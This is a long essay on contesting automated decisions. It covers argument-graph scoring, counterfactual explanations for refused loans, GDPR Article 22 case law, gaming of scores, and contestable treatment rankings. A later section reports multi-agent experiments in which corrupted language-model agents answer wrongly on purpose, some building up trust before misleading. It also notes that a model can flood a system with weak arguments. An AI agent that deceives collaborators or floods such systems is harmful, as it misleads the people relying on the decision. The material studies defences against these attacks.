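Measuring the change by straight-line distance gives a different answer but doesn't remove the problem, because the claim's own base score still moves twice as far as the score of either piece of evidence. The smallest change by this measure raises the claim to 0.5, raises the supporter to 0.65 and lowers the attacker to 0.65, a distance of 0.12.

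Asserting the conclusion isn't always enough. In the loan example, raising the claim's base score to 1 brings its strength only to 0.33, because attack far exceeds support. No other single change is enough either. If the claim's base score has to stay at 0.5, the smallest sufficient adjustment removes most of the evidence of poor credit and late payments, for a total change of about 0.91. If the claim's base score can change too, the total falls to about 0.76, nearly half of which comes from raising that score from 0.5 to 0.84. The applicant then has less evidence to refute, because an assertion that she should get the loan makes up the difference.

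A contestable system should therefore restrict what its search for the smallest change may alter. Kampik and colleagues' list of changeable arguments makes this possible, and their method can also handle the earlier problem. To require that a claim reach a strength of exactly 0.5, one adds a dummy argument with a fixed strength of 0.5 and asks for a ranking in which the two are tied. If the claim is left off the list of changeable arguments, the person contesting has to change the evidence.

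But a complete ban on disputing the claim's base score would go too far, because nobody could then challenge the burden of proof or any unexplained rating that a language model had given the claim.

A compromise would be to let anyone reset the claim's starting point to a neutral 0.5, and to require evidence for any further change. In the small example, this would raise the claim's strength from 0.36 to 0.45. The person contesting would then need evidence that strengthens the supporter by only 0.1 instead of 0.27. Where there are good reasons for a different starting point, such as a presumption of innocence, people could dispute that starting point separately, as a rule for all similar cases.

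## Refused loans, and whether the smallest change is a ground for contesting

An applicant who can see a bank's argument graph can at least dispute the reasons in it. Most refused applicants can't, because their credit score came from an opaque model that the bank itself may not understand. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining such refusals with counterfactuals, the same kind of explanation that CE-QArg gives for argument graphs. This doesn't require looking inside the model. The bank might tell the applicant, for instance, that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. As originally proposed, the explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but most programs give one that is fairly small and not necessarily the smallest.

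Counterfactual explanations take little computation and are easy to understand, and they have become the usual way to offer people recourse. Wachter and colleagues hoped the explanations would also help people contest decisions. But telling an applicant what would have changed the verdict does not by itself show that the verdict was wrong.

### Contesting as the complement of recourse

Freiesleben and colleagues define recourse and contesting by what the applicant believes about herself. If she seeks recourse, she accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and looks for a change that would both get her the loan and lead her to repay it. If she contests, she maintains that she would have repaid it, so only the decision has to change.

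Their definitions compare the bank's decision with two standards. Suppose the bank lends when the probability of repayment is above a threshold, τ.

- The normatively correct decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability that someone with her features x repays.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the bank's record of her features, which may contain mistakes.

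A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if her true features justified a loan by the bank's threshold, τ. For example, if τ is 0.8 and the model gives a 0.7 probability of repayment to someone whose true probability is 0.85, she has an epistemic ground for contesting. If her true probability is also 0.7, the refusal is epistemically correct, even though seven in ten such applicants would have repaid. Those seven each have a normative ground but can rarely prove it, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid loans the bank never made.

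Under these definitions, applicants contest a decision by appealing to the bank's own principles, which is useful because most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court. The definitions don't cover anyone who thinks that the threshold is unfair or that the data reflect past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest on those grounds, but set them aside.

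### Why an absurd counterfactual may not overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of simple questions, on records of 1,000 German credit applicants. For each refusal, they looked for the smallest change to a single feature that would have reversed it. One applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 would have got the loan by asking for 1,382.

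This conflicts with two common intuitions. Nearly identical applications should get the same answer (continuity), and asking for more money should not help (monotonicity). But as with the defendant who would get bail only if a felony were added, the model's mistake may be approving the imaginary application, and the real refusal may be correct even if both intuitions are right.

They use a model with one feature, x, between 0 and 1, to prove the general point. The true probability of repayment is x, and the bank's threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. The first three rows of the table follow their examples, and the last is an addition.

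| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Lend | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26, which conflicts with continuity, but the bank was right to refuse her. (The published example uses 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5, which is not above the threshold.) For an applicant at 0.60, a tool that reports the direction of each feature's effect would show that a higher x lowers the estimate. This conflicts with monotonicity, yet everyone within 0.1 of that applicant gets the right decision.

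The argument is logically sound, but it may underrate how useful a violation of monotonicity is to a refused applicant. The applicant at 0.80 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.74, with a worse record. She can ask the bank whether it stands by that approval. If it does, monotonicity requires it to approve her too, and if it doesn't, it admits that its model approves loans it shouldn't. The bank can still disown the approval at 0.74 and keep refusing her, but it should then have to give a reason that doesn't rest on the score.

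The German example shows what can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. Freiesleben and colleagues reported the refused applicant whose counterfactual was closest. They also let the tree grow without limit, as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely. The tree was right about 68% of test cases, while 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, so a bank that approved everybody would have been right slightly more often.

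### Errors that a counterfactual reveals or misses

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish information that is enough to start a review from information that is enough to overturn a decision, and require only the first. Much of their apparent disagreement with Freiesleben and colleagues comes from this choice. If a model scores a request for 1,382 above one for 1,344, the applicant surely has a reason to ask for a review, whatever the review finds.

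Counterfactuals are most powerful in complaints of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be a sufficient ground by itself, because the complaint is about what the model relied on and the counterfactual is direct evidence of that. The rejected candidate doesn't have to show that a white candidate would have deserved the interview, whereas the applicant for 1,344 does need to know whether the loan for 1,382 would have been a mistake.

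A person contesting a decision often needs facts beyond the counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs with employers that used personality tests to screen candidates, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. His case required that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, which another candidate with the same counterfactual might lack.

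The smallest change that would reverse a decision can also be the wrong one to consider. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate, Kenji, whom a company would have hired if he had one more year of experience. It would also have hired him if he were white, but its program counts that as a larger change and doesn't report it. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race anyway, since any measure of how similar two people are is open to dispute. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can therefore lead a rejected candidate to seek more experience when he should be contesting the decision.

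Checking each forbidden feature separately isn't enough. A model might reject a black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a black man, but would have been accepted as a white man. Changes to combinations of features therefore have to be checked too, and with ten yes-or-no features there are 1,023 possible changes, counting those to a single feature.

Some models rely on a generally sound pattern that doesn't fit the person being judged. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and wouldn't have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. He can use the counterfactual to identify which pattern to dispute, if he knows enough medicine to see why it fails in his case.

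Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that a ratio below some value would have been enough, she would notice the error, because her real ratio is already below that value. If the bank happened to mention her savings instead, she would not discover the error. It would be simpler to show her the bank's record of her data.

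Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, which a case worker would help them choose. Behm could then have asked about the test instead of being told that a PhD would have helped. They limit the number of questions because someone with enough answers might be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

### Evidence about the refusal itself

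Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that bears on the applicant's own case. The clearest example is a factual error in her file, such as another person's court judgment. If she proves the error and the model approves her corrected record, the bank can refuse her only by rejecting the model it relies on. To find out which corrections would change the decision, she needs to see her record and test some alternative values.

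Another kind of evidence comes from training the model again. Some choices in training are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start it, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues propose training many of them and reporting how they split:

minimum chance of error = the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

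If 30 of 100 models approve an applicant and 70 refuse her, either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Estimates of this minimum from small samples are too low on average. When the true split is even, two models picked at random agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, so the average estimate is 25% instead of 50%.

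The split between the models shows that the applicant's result depended partly on luck. That is a good reason for a person to examine her case, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan, since the 30 models that approve her may be the mistaken ones. Even if every model refused her, that wouldn't prove the refusal correct, because they all learned from the same data and may share its faults.

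The applicant can also offer evidence that the model never considered, as a student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues justify this with a proof that an ideal decision maker with more evidence makes no more mistakes on average. But the proof requires a decision threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is at least 0.8, and it has 200 similar applicants, of whom 170 would repay. It lends to all of them and makes 30 mistakes. A new fact then divides them into 100 people of whom 95 would repay and 100 of whom 75 would. The bank now refuses the second group, so it makes 80 mistakes: 5 loans that aren't repaid and 75 refusals of people who would have repaid.

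The bank is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 0.8 treats a default as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and with that weighting the total of the two errors falls from 120 to 95. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can lead to more wrongful refusals. The proof assumes that the bank sees the new fact about everybody, while in practice applicants volunteer what helps them. The bank also has no model for arbitrary evidence, so each applicant has to persuade a person that her evidence should change the outcome.

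### What European law gives the applicant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows them. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The right to contest belongs to the person the decision concerns, so a bank can't dismiss her challenge just because she stands to gain from it.

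The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores, and banks decide how to use them. The agency could therefore deny making any decision, while the bank could say that a person had made it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are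 a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the customer may see.

A counterfactual might therefore satisfy the duty to explain and still give the applicant no ground for contesting. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR supports giving applicants more than this. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit new evidence. They also read the right to an explanation as covering tests with alternative values and information about how the verdicts of equally good models differ. They cite recital 71 as well, under which companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. These readings are plausible, but recitals only guide interpretation, and the two rulings don't go that far.

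Article 22(3) gives very little detail about how contesting should work. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, distinguish contestation rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, from contestation standards, which state a right and leave the details to others. They also ask whether the law provides just a procedure or also substantive grounds on which a challenge can succeed. Article 22(3) looks like a standard with few substantive grounds. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), which summarises their work, an effective right needs meaningful notice, an explanation, a chance of human review and a way to correct mistakes. The same article argues that the company should carry the burden of proof. That would help the applicant at 0.80, because the bank would have to explain why it prefers a worse record to hers.

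Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, treats access to evidence as the first requirement for contesting a decision. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 understands the decision but can't check the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart concludes from 168 legal cases that a challenger must first get the evidence and then find a legal rule under which it counts. Article 22(3) does not clearly provide either the access or the rule.

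The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. At present, a company that relies on a contract to justify an automated decision must show that the automation is necessary. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns that a company might pass the revised test just because it had designed its service around automation. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), which later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

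The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes the GDPR changes in that position and mentions none to Article 22, though one of the changes would let companies treat some abusive requests for data as excessive. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament start once its members agree their own position. Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected negotiations to continue into 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a change.

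### How the same information helps people game a score

The counterfactual gave the German applicant a doubtful ground for contesting, but it is an excellent guide to reapplying, because she can simply ask for 1,382. Doing so would be gaming, since it would change her score without changing her ability to repay. Real improvement would change that ability, and a sound challenge would show that the original score had misjudged it.

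| What the applicant does | Would have repaid before | Would repay afterwards | Approval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves her finances | No | Yes | Correct |
| Games the score | No | No | Wrong |
| Contests on sound grounds | Yes | Yes | Correct |

An applicant the bank wrongly refused could game the score too, and would then get the loan she deserved. That might be quicker than contesting the refusal, but it would leave the mistake uncorrected for the next applicant.

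Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave gaming a mathematical form in 2016, under the name strategic classification. A decision maker announces a rule, f. Each person sees it and can change her features from x to x′ at a cost, c(x, x′). She chooses the x′ that gives her the most after costs:

value of the decision f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The decision maker expects this, and looks for a rule that still gives people the decisions their original features deserve.

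Suppose a bank looks only at an applicant's savings balance on the day she applies, and that people with at least €6,000 of their own savings repay while others don't. The loan is worth €200 to each applicant. She can inflate her balance by borrowing from a relative for the day, which costs her €100 for every €1,000, so she will borrow at most €2,000. If the bank sets its threshold at €6,000, people with only €4,000 of their own can get loans. If it raises the threshold to €8,000, only people with at least €6,000 of their own can reach it, so the bank again lends to exactly the people who would repay.

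But this harms honest applicants. Someone with €6,500 of her own now has to spend €150 to inflate her balance, and if she refuses to pretend, she doesn't get a loan she would have repaid. The remedy also fails when some people can inflate their balances more cheaply than others.

| Cost of adding €1,000 for a day | Most she will add | Own savings needed with a €6,000 threshold | Own savings needed with an €8,000 threshold |
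|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €4,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| €100 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| €200 | €1,000 | €5,000 | €7,000 |

With the higher threshold, an applicant with generous relatives gets a loan on €4,000 of savings and defaults, while an applicant without such relatives needs €7,000. Huang and Grote also worry that disclosure may widen existing inequalities, because people in privileged positions can usually exploit what they know about a model more easily.

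The basic theory classifies everybody by their original features, so it treats every change as gaming. But an applicant with €4,000 might spend a year saving another €2,000, and the habit of saving or the extra money might make her able to repay. On the day she applies, she has the same balance as someone who started with €4,000 and borrowed €2,000 that morning. If the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold to €8,000 to keep out people who borrow to raise their balance, it refuses her even though she did exactly what it recommended in its explanation. A year of bank statements would separate the two applicants better than a higher threshold, because a year of saving is much harder to fake than a balance on one day.

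Limiting the number of questions gives little protection when a score depends on one feature. If the savings threshold lies somewhere between zero and €16,000, six yes-or-no answers can locate it to within €250. What people ask about matters more. Huang and Grote observe that the features useful for contesting, such as race, sex and age, tend to be hard to change, while recourse needs features that people can change. An applicant who learns that the model would have approved her as a man has strong evidence of discrimination, but she can't readily use it to game the model. Showing her the bank's record of her own debts is similarly safe. Telling her the smallest change to her savings or requested amount that would get the loan approved carries the most risk and gives her the weakest ground for contesting.

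## A ranking of treatments to which users may add evidence

An applicant refused by a bank has to persuade someone there to look at new evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems to which users could add evidence themselves. The systems would rank hypotheses, such as possible treatments for a patient, and users who disagreed could change the ranking by disputing a score or adding an argument. This would make contesting much easier, including for users with bad evidence.

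The proposal builds on evaluative AI, an approach that co-author Tim Miller put forward in 2023. Most decision-support programs recommend one option and explain it. According to studies that Yin and colleagues cite, people tend to either over-rely on these recommendations or dismiss them, without much deliberation in either case. An evaluative program lays out several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and leaves the decision to the user. Yin and colleagues would add a ranking. They describe it as the program's preferences and not a final decision, though a busy doctor may well treat it as final.

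### The pneumonia example

Their example concerns a patient who may have viral pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia or asthma. In the argument graph, evidence such as a high fever, a cough or a positive PCR test bears on the diagnoses, and the diagnoses bear on three treatments. Each diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis about the symptoms and also evidence about the treatments. Every argument starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1. A formula called O-QuAD, which other researchers developed to detect fraud in online shopping, then gives anti-viral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each. A bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. (Yin and colleagues warn that the links are not clinically validated.)

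Suppose the doctor adds that the patient is allergic to the antibiotic. This counts against only one of the two leading treatments, so it would normally leave the anti-viral alone in first place. Because the two were tied, even a weak or false objection could have this effect.

The doctor could also dispute the evidence behind a diagnosis, for instance by arguing that the PCR sample was contaminated. The graph allows evidence about other evidence, whereas Miller's original proposal linked evidence only to hypotheses. But it may be unclear what she is disputing, because a symptom's base score can represent either its severity or the system's confidence in it. A reliable report of a mild fever and a doubtful report of a high one could get the same score, though they call for different objections.

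### What a good ranking requires

Yin and colleagues list seven principles for such rankings. Three of them bear most directly on contesting.

- **Monotonicity.** Adding evidence for a hypothesis, or strengthening it, should never lower the hypothesis's rank.
- **Dominance.** If two hypotheses have equivalent evidence against them, the one with more or stronger evidence in its favour should rank at least as high.
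- **Robustness.** Small changes in the evidence should not cause large or counterintuitive reversals.

The others are balance (equal evidence for and against cancels out), equivalence (hypotheses with the same evidence rank equally), explainability and contestability.

Dominance depends on how a formula combines evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start at 0.5 with nothing against them. One has three supporters of 0.3 and the other a single supporter of 0.8. DF-QuAD ranks the hypothesis with one supporter higher, at 0.90 against 0.83, while quadratic energy ranks the one with three supporters higher, at 0.72 against 0.70. Yin and colleagues refer to the "aggregated weight" of the evidence but do not specify how to calculate it.

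They also imagine agents with different medical expertise, each of which adds the part of the graph about a different treatment. A treatment could then rank higher because its specialist wrote more arguments, even if no one meant to manipulate the result.

### When stronger evidence lowers a rank

Yin and colleagues write that several formulas, including O-QuAD, are known to satisfy monotonicity, and they cite their paper *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*. The proof in that paper is for arguments with a single path to their target, and it doesn't cover O-QuAD. It also concerns strengths, not ranks, and a hypothesis's rank also depends on how strong its rivals are.

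A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. One piece of evidence supports two hypotheses. The first, h1, has a base score of 0.5, and its link from the evidence has a weight of 0.2. The second, h2, starts slightly lower, at 0.45, but its link has a weight of 0.9. If the evidence has strength e, DF-QuAD gives:

- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2e
- h2 = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.9e

| Strength of the evidence | Strength of h1 | Strength of h2 | Ranked first |
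|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.4995 | h1 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.6975 | h2 |

Both strengths rise, as the proof requires, but stronger evidence for h1 moves it down to second place. DF-QuAD therefore satisfies monotonicity for strengths but violates it for ranks. Quadratic energy also reverses the order, with h1 at 0.505 and h2 at 0.543 when the evidence is at 0.5.

The reversal can be good reasoning. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of one disease, a 25% chance of another and a 45% chance of something else, and that these would cause a fever in 60%, 90% and 10% of cases. A fever then raises the probability of the first disease to 40% and of the second to 50%. It is evidence for both but stronger evidence for the second, so a doctor should now rank the second first, and a formula that prevented this would be worse.

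The principle does hold for evidence that bears on only one hypothesis. If a supporter has a single path to h1 and none to its rivals, strengthening the supporter can't lower h1's strength and doesn't change theirs, so h1 keeps its place in the ranking or rises. But medical evidence often bears on several hypotheses. In the pneumonia example, Yin and colleagues mention a cough as evidence about asthma and also list it among the symptoms that most influence the anti-viral's strength.

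A doctor who wants to defend h1 therefore needs to ask whether her evidence supports it more than it supports the alternatives. Someone who wants h2 to win could exploit the same effect by strengthening evidence that appears to help h1. A system would help with both problems if it showed users how a change would affect every hypothesis before they confirmed it.

### Small changes near a tie

In the example, h2 overtakes h1 when the evidence reaches about 0.127, so raising the evidence from 0.12 to 0.13 reverses their order. Any formula that changes strengths gradually and lets evidence reverse an order must have a point where a tiny change in the evidence reverses it.

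Yin and colleagues ask only that small changes not cause large or counterintuitive reversals, and they say it is unclear whether existing formulas ensure even that. A small change that swaps two nearly equal treatments might be acceptable, but with ten nearly equal treatments, the same change could move one from last place to first.

A designer could print the strengths beside the ranks, so that a doctor who sees 0.513 and 0.514 can tell that the order means little. This would be simpler than treating strengths within 0.02 of each other as tied. Under that rule, 0.500 ties with 0.515, and 0.515 ties with 0.530, but 0.530 still ranks above 0.500. Yin and colleagues' definition of a ranking excludes this, because it requires that if one hypothesis ranks at least as high as a second, and the second ranks at least as high as a third, then the first ranks at least as high as the third.

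### How many weak arguments it takes

Openness also lets people add misleading or poor evidence, deliberately or by accident. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and name two "partial safeguards", permissioned contribution and trust weighting. They give no formula for either, but DF-QuAD shows what each would do in a simple case.

Without support, a claim with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.6 has a strength of 0.20. If a user adds n supporters, each of strength only 0.1, their combined support is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Eight supporters give 0.570, which is less than the attacker's 0.6, so the claim still doesn't count as true. Nine give 0.613, which raises the claim's strength to 0.506, and it counts as true.

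If the system multiplies each of this user's arguments by a trust weight of 0.2, each supporting argument contributes 0.02 instead of 0.1. Changing the verdict then takes 46 of them instead of nine, but a language model can write 46 bad arguments about as easily as nine.

The same weight also stops an honest newcomer from changing the verdict with one good argument. Suppose her argument has a strength of 0.8. At full weight, it would raise the claim to 0.60 and change the verdict. At a trust weight of 0.2, it counts for 0.16, and the claim stays at 0.28. Even an argument of strength 1 would count for only 0.2, so she would need five of them to overcome an attacking argument of strength 0.6.

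The table compares these rules and adds another, which counts only the strongest of a group of similar arguments.

| Rule | Claim after nine arguments of 0.1 | Claim after one argument of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts fully | 0.51 (true) | 0.60 (true) |
| Trust weight of 0.2 | 0.28 (false) | 0.28 (false) |
| Contributor not admitted | 0.20 (false) | 0.20 (false) |
| Strongest of similar arguments counts | 0.25 (false) | 0.60 (true) |

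Trust weighting leaves the two contributors almost level, because it discounts people without considering what they submit. Permissioned contribution works like a trust weight of 0 for outsiders and 1 for everyone admitted. It stops any number of outsiders, honest or not, but an admitted person can still change the verdict with nine weak arguments. (YouTube restricts access to its main tool for copyright claims, and Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, makes contributors earn the right to write notes.)

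Counting only the strongest of several similar arguments separates the two contributors much better, but somebody has to decide which arguments are similar. A manipulator could disguise copies by varying their wording. And if two doctors noticed the same symptom independently, their agreement would not get the extra weight it deserves.

### Trust, independence and monotonicity

Flooding works because DF-QuAD combines arguments as if they were independent. Research on truth discovery, the problem of finding out which of several conflicting sources are right, has the same difficulty. As Singleton (2020) explains in *On the Link Between Truth Discovery and Bipolar Abstract Argumentation*, truth discovery methods estimate trust in sources and belief in claims together. Sources gain trust by making believable claims, and claims become more believable when trusted sources make them.

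*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes one such method, TruthFinder, which multiplies together each source's chance of being wrong, the same calculation DF-QuAD uses to combine support. Nine sources with a trust of 0.1 each would therefore make a claim 61% likely to be true, before further adjustments. That is the chance that at least one of nine independent statements is right, but nine sources making the same claim are either all right or all wrong. TruthFinder includes a damping factor to compensate for sources that depend on one another. Even a perfect record of each source's reliability would not remove the problem, because, as *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery* (2018) points out, such a record allows the best possible combination of claims only if the sources make them independently.

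Trust weighting can also break monotonicity if the weights depend on what people submit. Fixed weights are safe because they act like the link weights that Yin and colleagues' proofs cover. Suppose a contributor with a trust weight of 0.9 supports the claim with an argument of 0.8, which counts for 0.72 and brings the claim to 0.56. She then adds a poor argument of 0.1 on the same side, and the system lowers her trust to 0.6. Her arguments now count for 0.48 and 0.06, and their combined support is 0.51. The claim falls to 0.46, so the verdict changes from true to false even though she only added support.

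Although a designer might accept this as a fair penalty for bad arguments, it would give contributors a reason to withhold weak evidence even when that evidence is honest. Updating trust only after the verdict, for use in later cases, would avoid the problem within a single case.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* describes a stricter use of credibility, in which scores are given to pieces of evidence and not to the people who submit them. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. This rule prevents a hundred doubtful reports from defeating one credible report, but it also prevents a report scored at 0.79 from attacking a contradictory one scored at 0.80. A language model gives the final answer after seeing all the evidence, including the rejected pieces, so a large number of doubtful reports might still influence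 the answer.

### What experiments have measured

Yin and colleagues' position paper contains no experiments. The closest measurements come from systems that combine answers from several AI agents, some of which give wrong answers on purpose. These agents mostly vote on answers and do not add arguments to a graph, so the results are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, each running on a language model, and corrupted three of them. The agents solved 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and labelling the emotions in a text. For each kind of task, the paper averaged the results over 112 conditions, which differed in the attack, the mix of models and the choice of agents to corrupt.

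One of the methods they compared, Beta reputation, weights each agent by its record:

trust = (1 + good results) / (2 + good results + bad results)

An agent without a record starts at 0.5, and partly good results count as fractions. After an initial period, the system also drops the three agents with the lowest weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with equal votes and with Beta reputation.

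| Task | Equal votes, no attack | Equal votes, attack | Beta, no attack | Beta, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.3 | 43.8 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| Programming | 79.5 | 51.8 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| Emotions | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.5 | 19.6 |

Reputation prevented most of the damage, but in mathematics and programming it slightly reduced accuracy when nobody attacked. On these averages, equal votes would do better if attacks affected fewer than about 27% of runs in mathematics or about 11% in programming. Attacks might well be rarer than that in a hospital system used only by the hospital's staff, but they might not be on a public website.

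Having fewer voters didn't help by itself. When Zhang and colleagues picked seven agents at random, accuracy on the mathematics tasks under attack was 43.5%, about the same as with all ten. Restricting who takes part seems to help only if the restriction is related to reliability.

Records can also mislead, because an agent can behave well until people trust it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, seven honest agents answer a geometry problem correctly and three trusted attackers answer it incorrectly. The attackers win a weighted vote if their average weight is more than 7/3 times that of the honest agents. The researchers' system, MiniRep, therefore also checks each new answer and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. It got 62.0% of the mathematics answers right under attack and 66.8% without an attack.

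The improvement without an attack suggests that much of the benefit came from checking the answers themselves. But Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. In eight programming tests where attackers first built up a good record, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times and tied twice. The gains were only one to three percentage points, since the best alternative already scored 78% to 82%.

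The limit on related agents requires knowing which of them run on the same model. A register of commercial AI agents could record this, but website operators often can't tell which accounts belong to one person. The experiment also didn't measure how an honest newcomer would fare among established contributors, because all ten agents took part from the beginning.

In the earlier case, her argument of 0.8 needs a trust weight above 0.75 to overcome the attacker. Under the Beta formula, she would start with a trust weight of 0.5 and reach 0.8 after three good results in a row, but so would a manipulator willing to wait. A higher entry requirement would slow both down. A patient who challenges only one treatment decision in her life will never build up a record.

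*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams in which three of the five agents were adversaries. A language model judged how much each agent had contributed to the team's answer, and the system raised or lowered the agents' credibility accordingly. On school mathematics problems, this raised one group of agents' accuracy to 75.5%, from 65% with a coordinator that ignored credibility.

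A simple majority vote did better still on those problems, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries had switched to the correct answer during the discussion, which a determined human manipulator would be less likely to do. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suspect that the judge made mistakes about who had contributed what. When they replaced it with a weaker model, accuracy on the same problems fell by 54%. A much stronger judge would avoid these mistakes, but they point out that it might then be more effective to have it do the task itself.

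Ebrahimi and colleagues hide contribution scores from the agents to prevent gaming. This is reasonable for software agents but awkward for a contestable system, because people can't dispute a trust weight they aren't allowed to see. Someone whose evidence counted for a fifth of its value would have good reason to dispute that weight.

Scoring arguments by their content would be fairer to newcomers. In *MArgE*, a separate language model scores the arguments that other models write, so an argument's score doesn't depend on its author's record. This doesn't prevent flooding by itself, since nine arguments that each deserve 0.1 still combine to 0.613 under DF-QuAD. The scorer also has to give similar scores to arguments that mean the same thing. Freedman and colleagues tested this for their later system, which can answer "uncertain". With an untrained Qwen model as the scorer, the variance was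 0.013, a standard deviation of about 0.11. Training the scorer for consistency reduced the variance. Without that training, someone whose argument deserved 0.55 could try several wordings and submit one that scored above 0.6, enough to overcome the attacker.

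## Parties who choose which arguments to reveal

A user can change a ranking by flooding it with arguments. People can also change a verdict by leaving arguments out, without submitting anything false. A student accused of using AI knows whether his file history helps him, and the university knows which of its records would weaken its case. Either side can leave out what hurts it, because an automated judge receives only what the two sides submit.

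### Why a sceptical judge gets the evidence

Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything concealed is unfavourable, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing it.

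An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a student's file history is equally likely to be strong, moderate or weak evidence that he wrote his essay. A judge who saw the history would give his claim a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, respectively. The judge knows that the student has a history but not which kind.

| Students who stay silent | What silence is worth | Who does better by disclosing |
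|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.50 | Those with strong histories |
| Those with moderate or weak histories | 0.35 | Those with moderate histories |
| Those with weak histories | 0.20 | Nobody, but silence no longer helps either |

This works only if the judge rewards better evidence. If the judge treated strong histories as suspiciously perfect and rated the claim 0.1 whenever it saw one, a student with a strong history would do better to hide it and get 0.2. The judge could then no longer tell the best cases from the worst.

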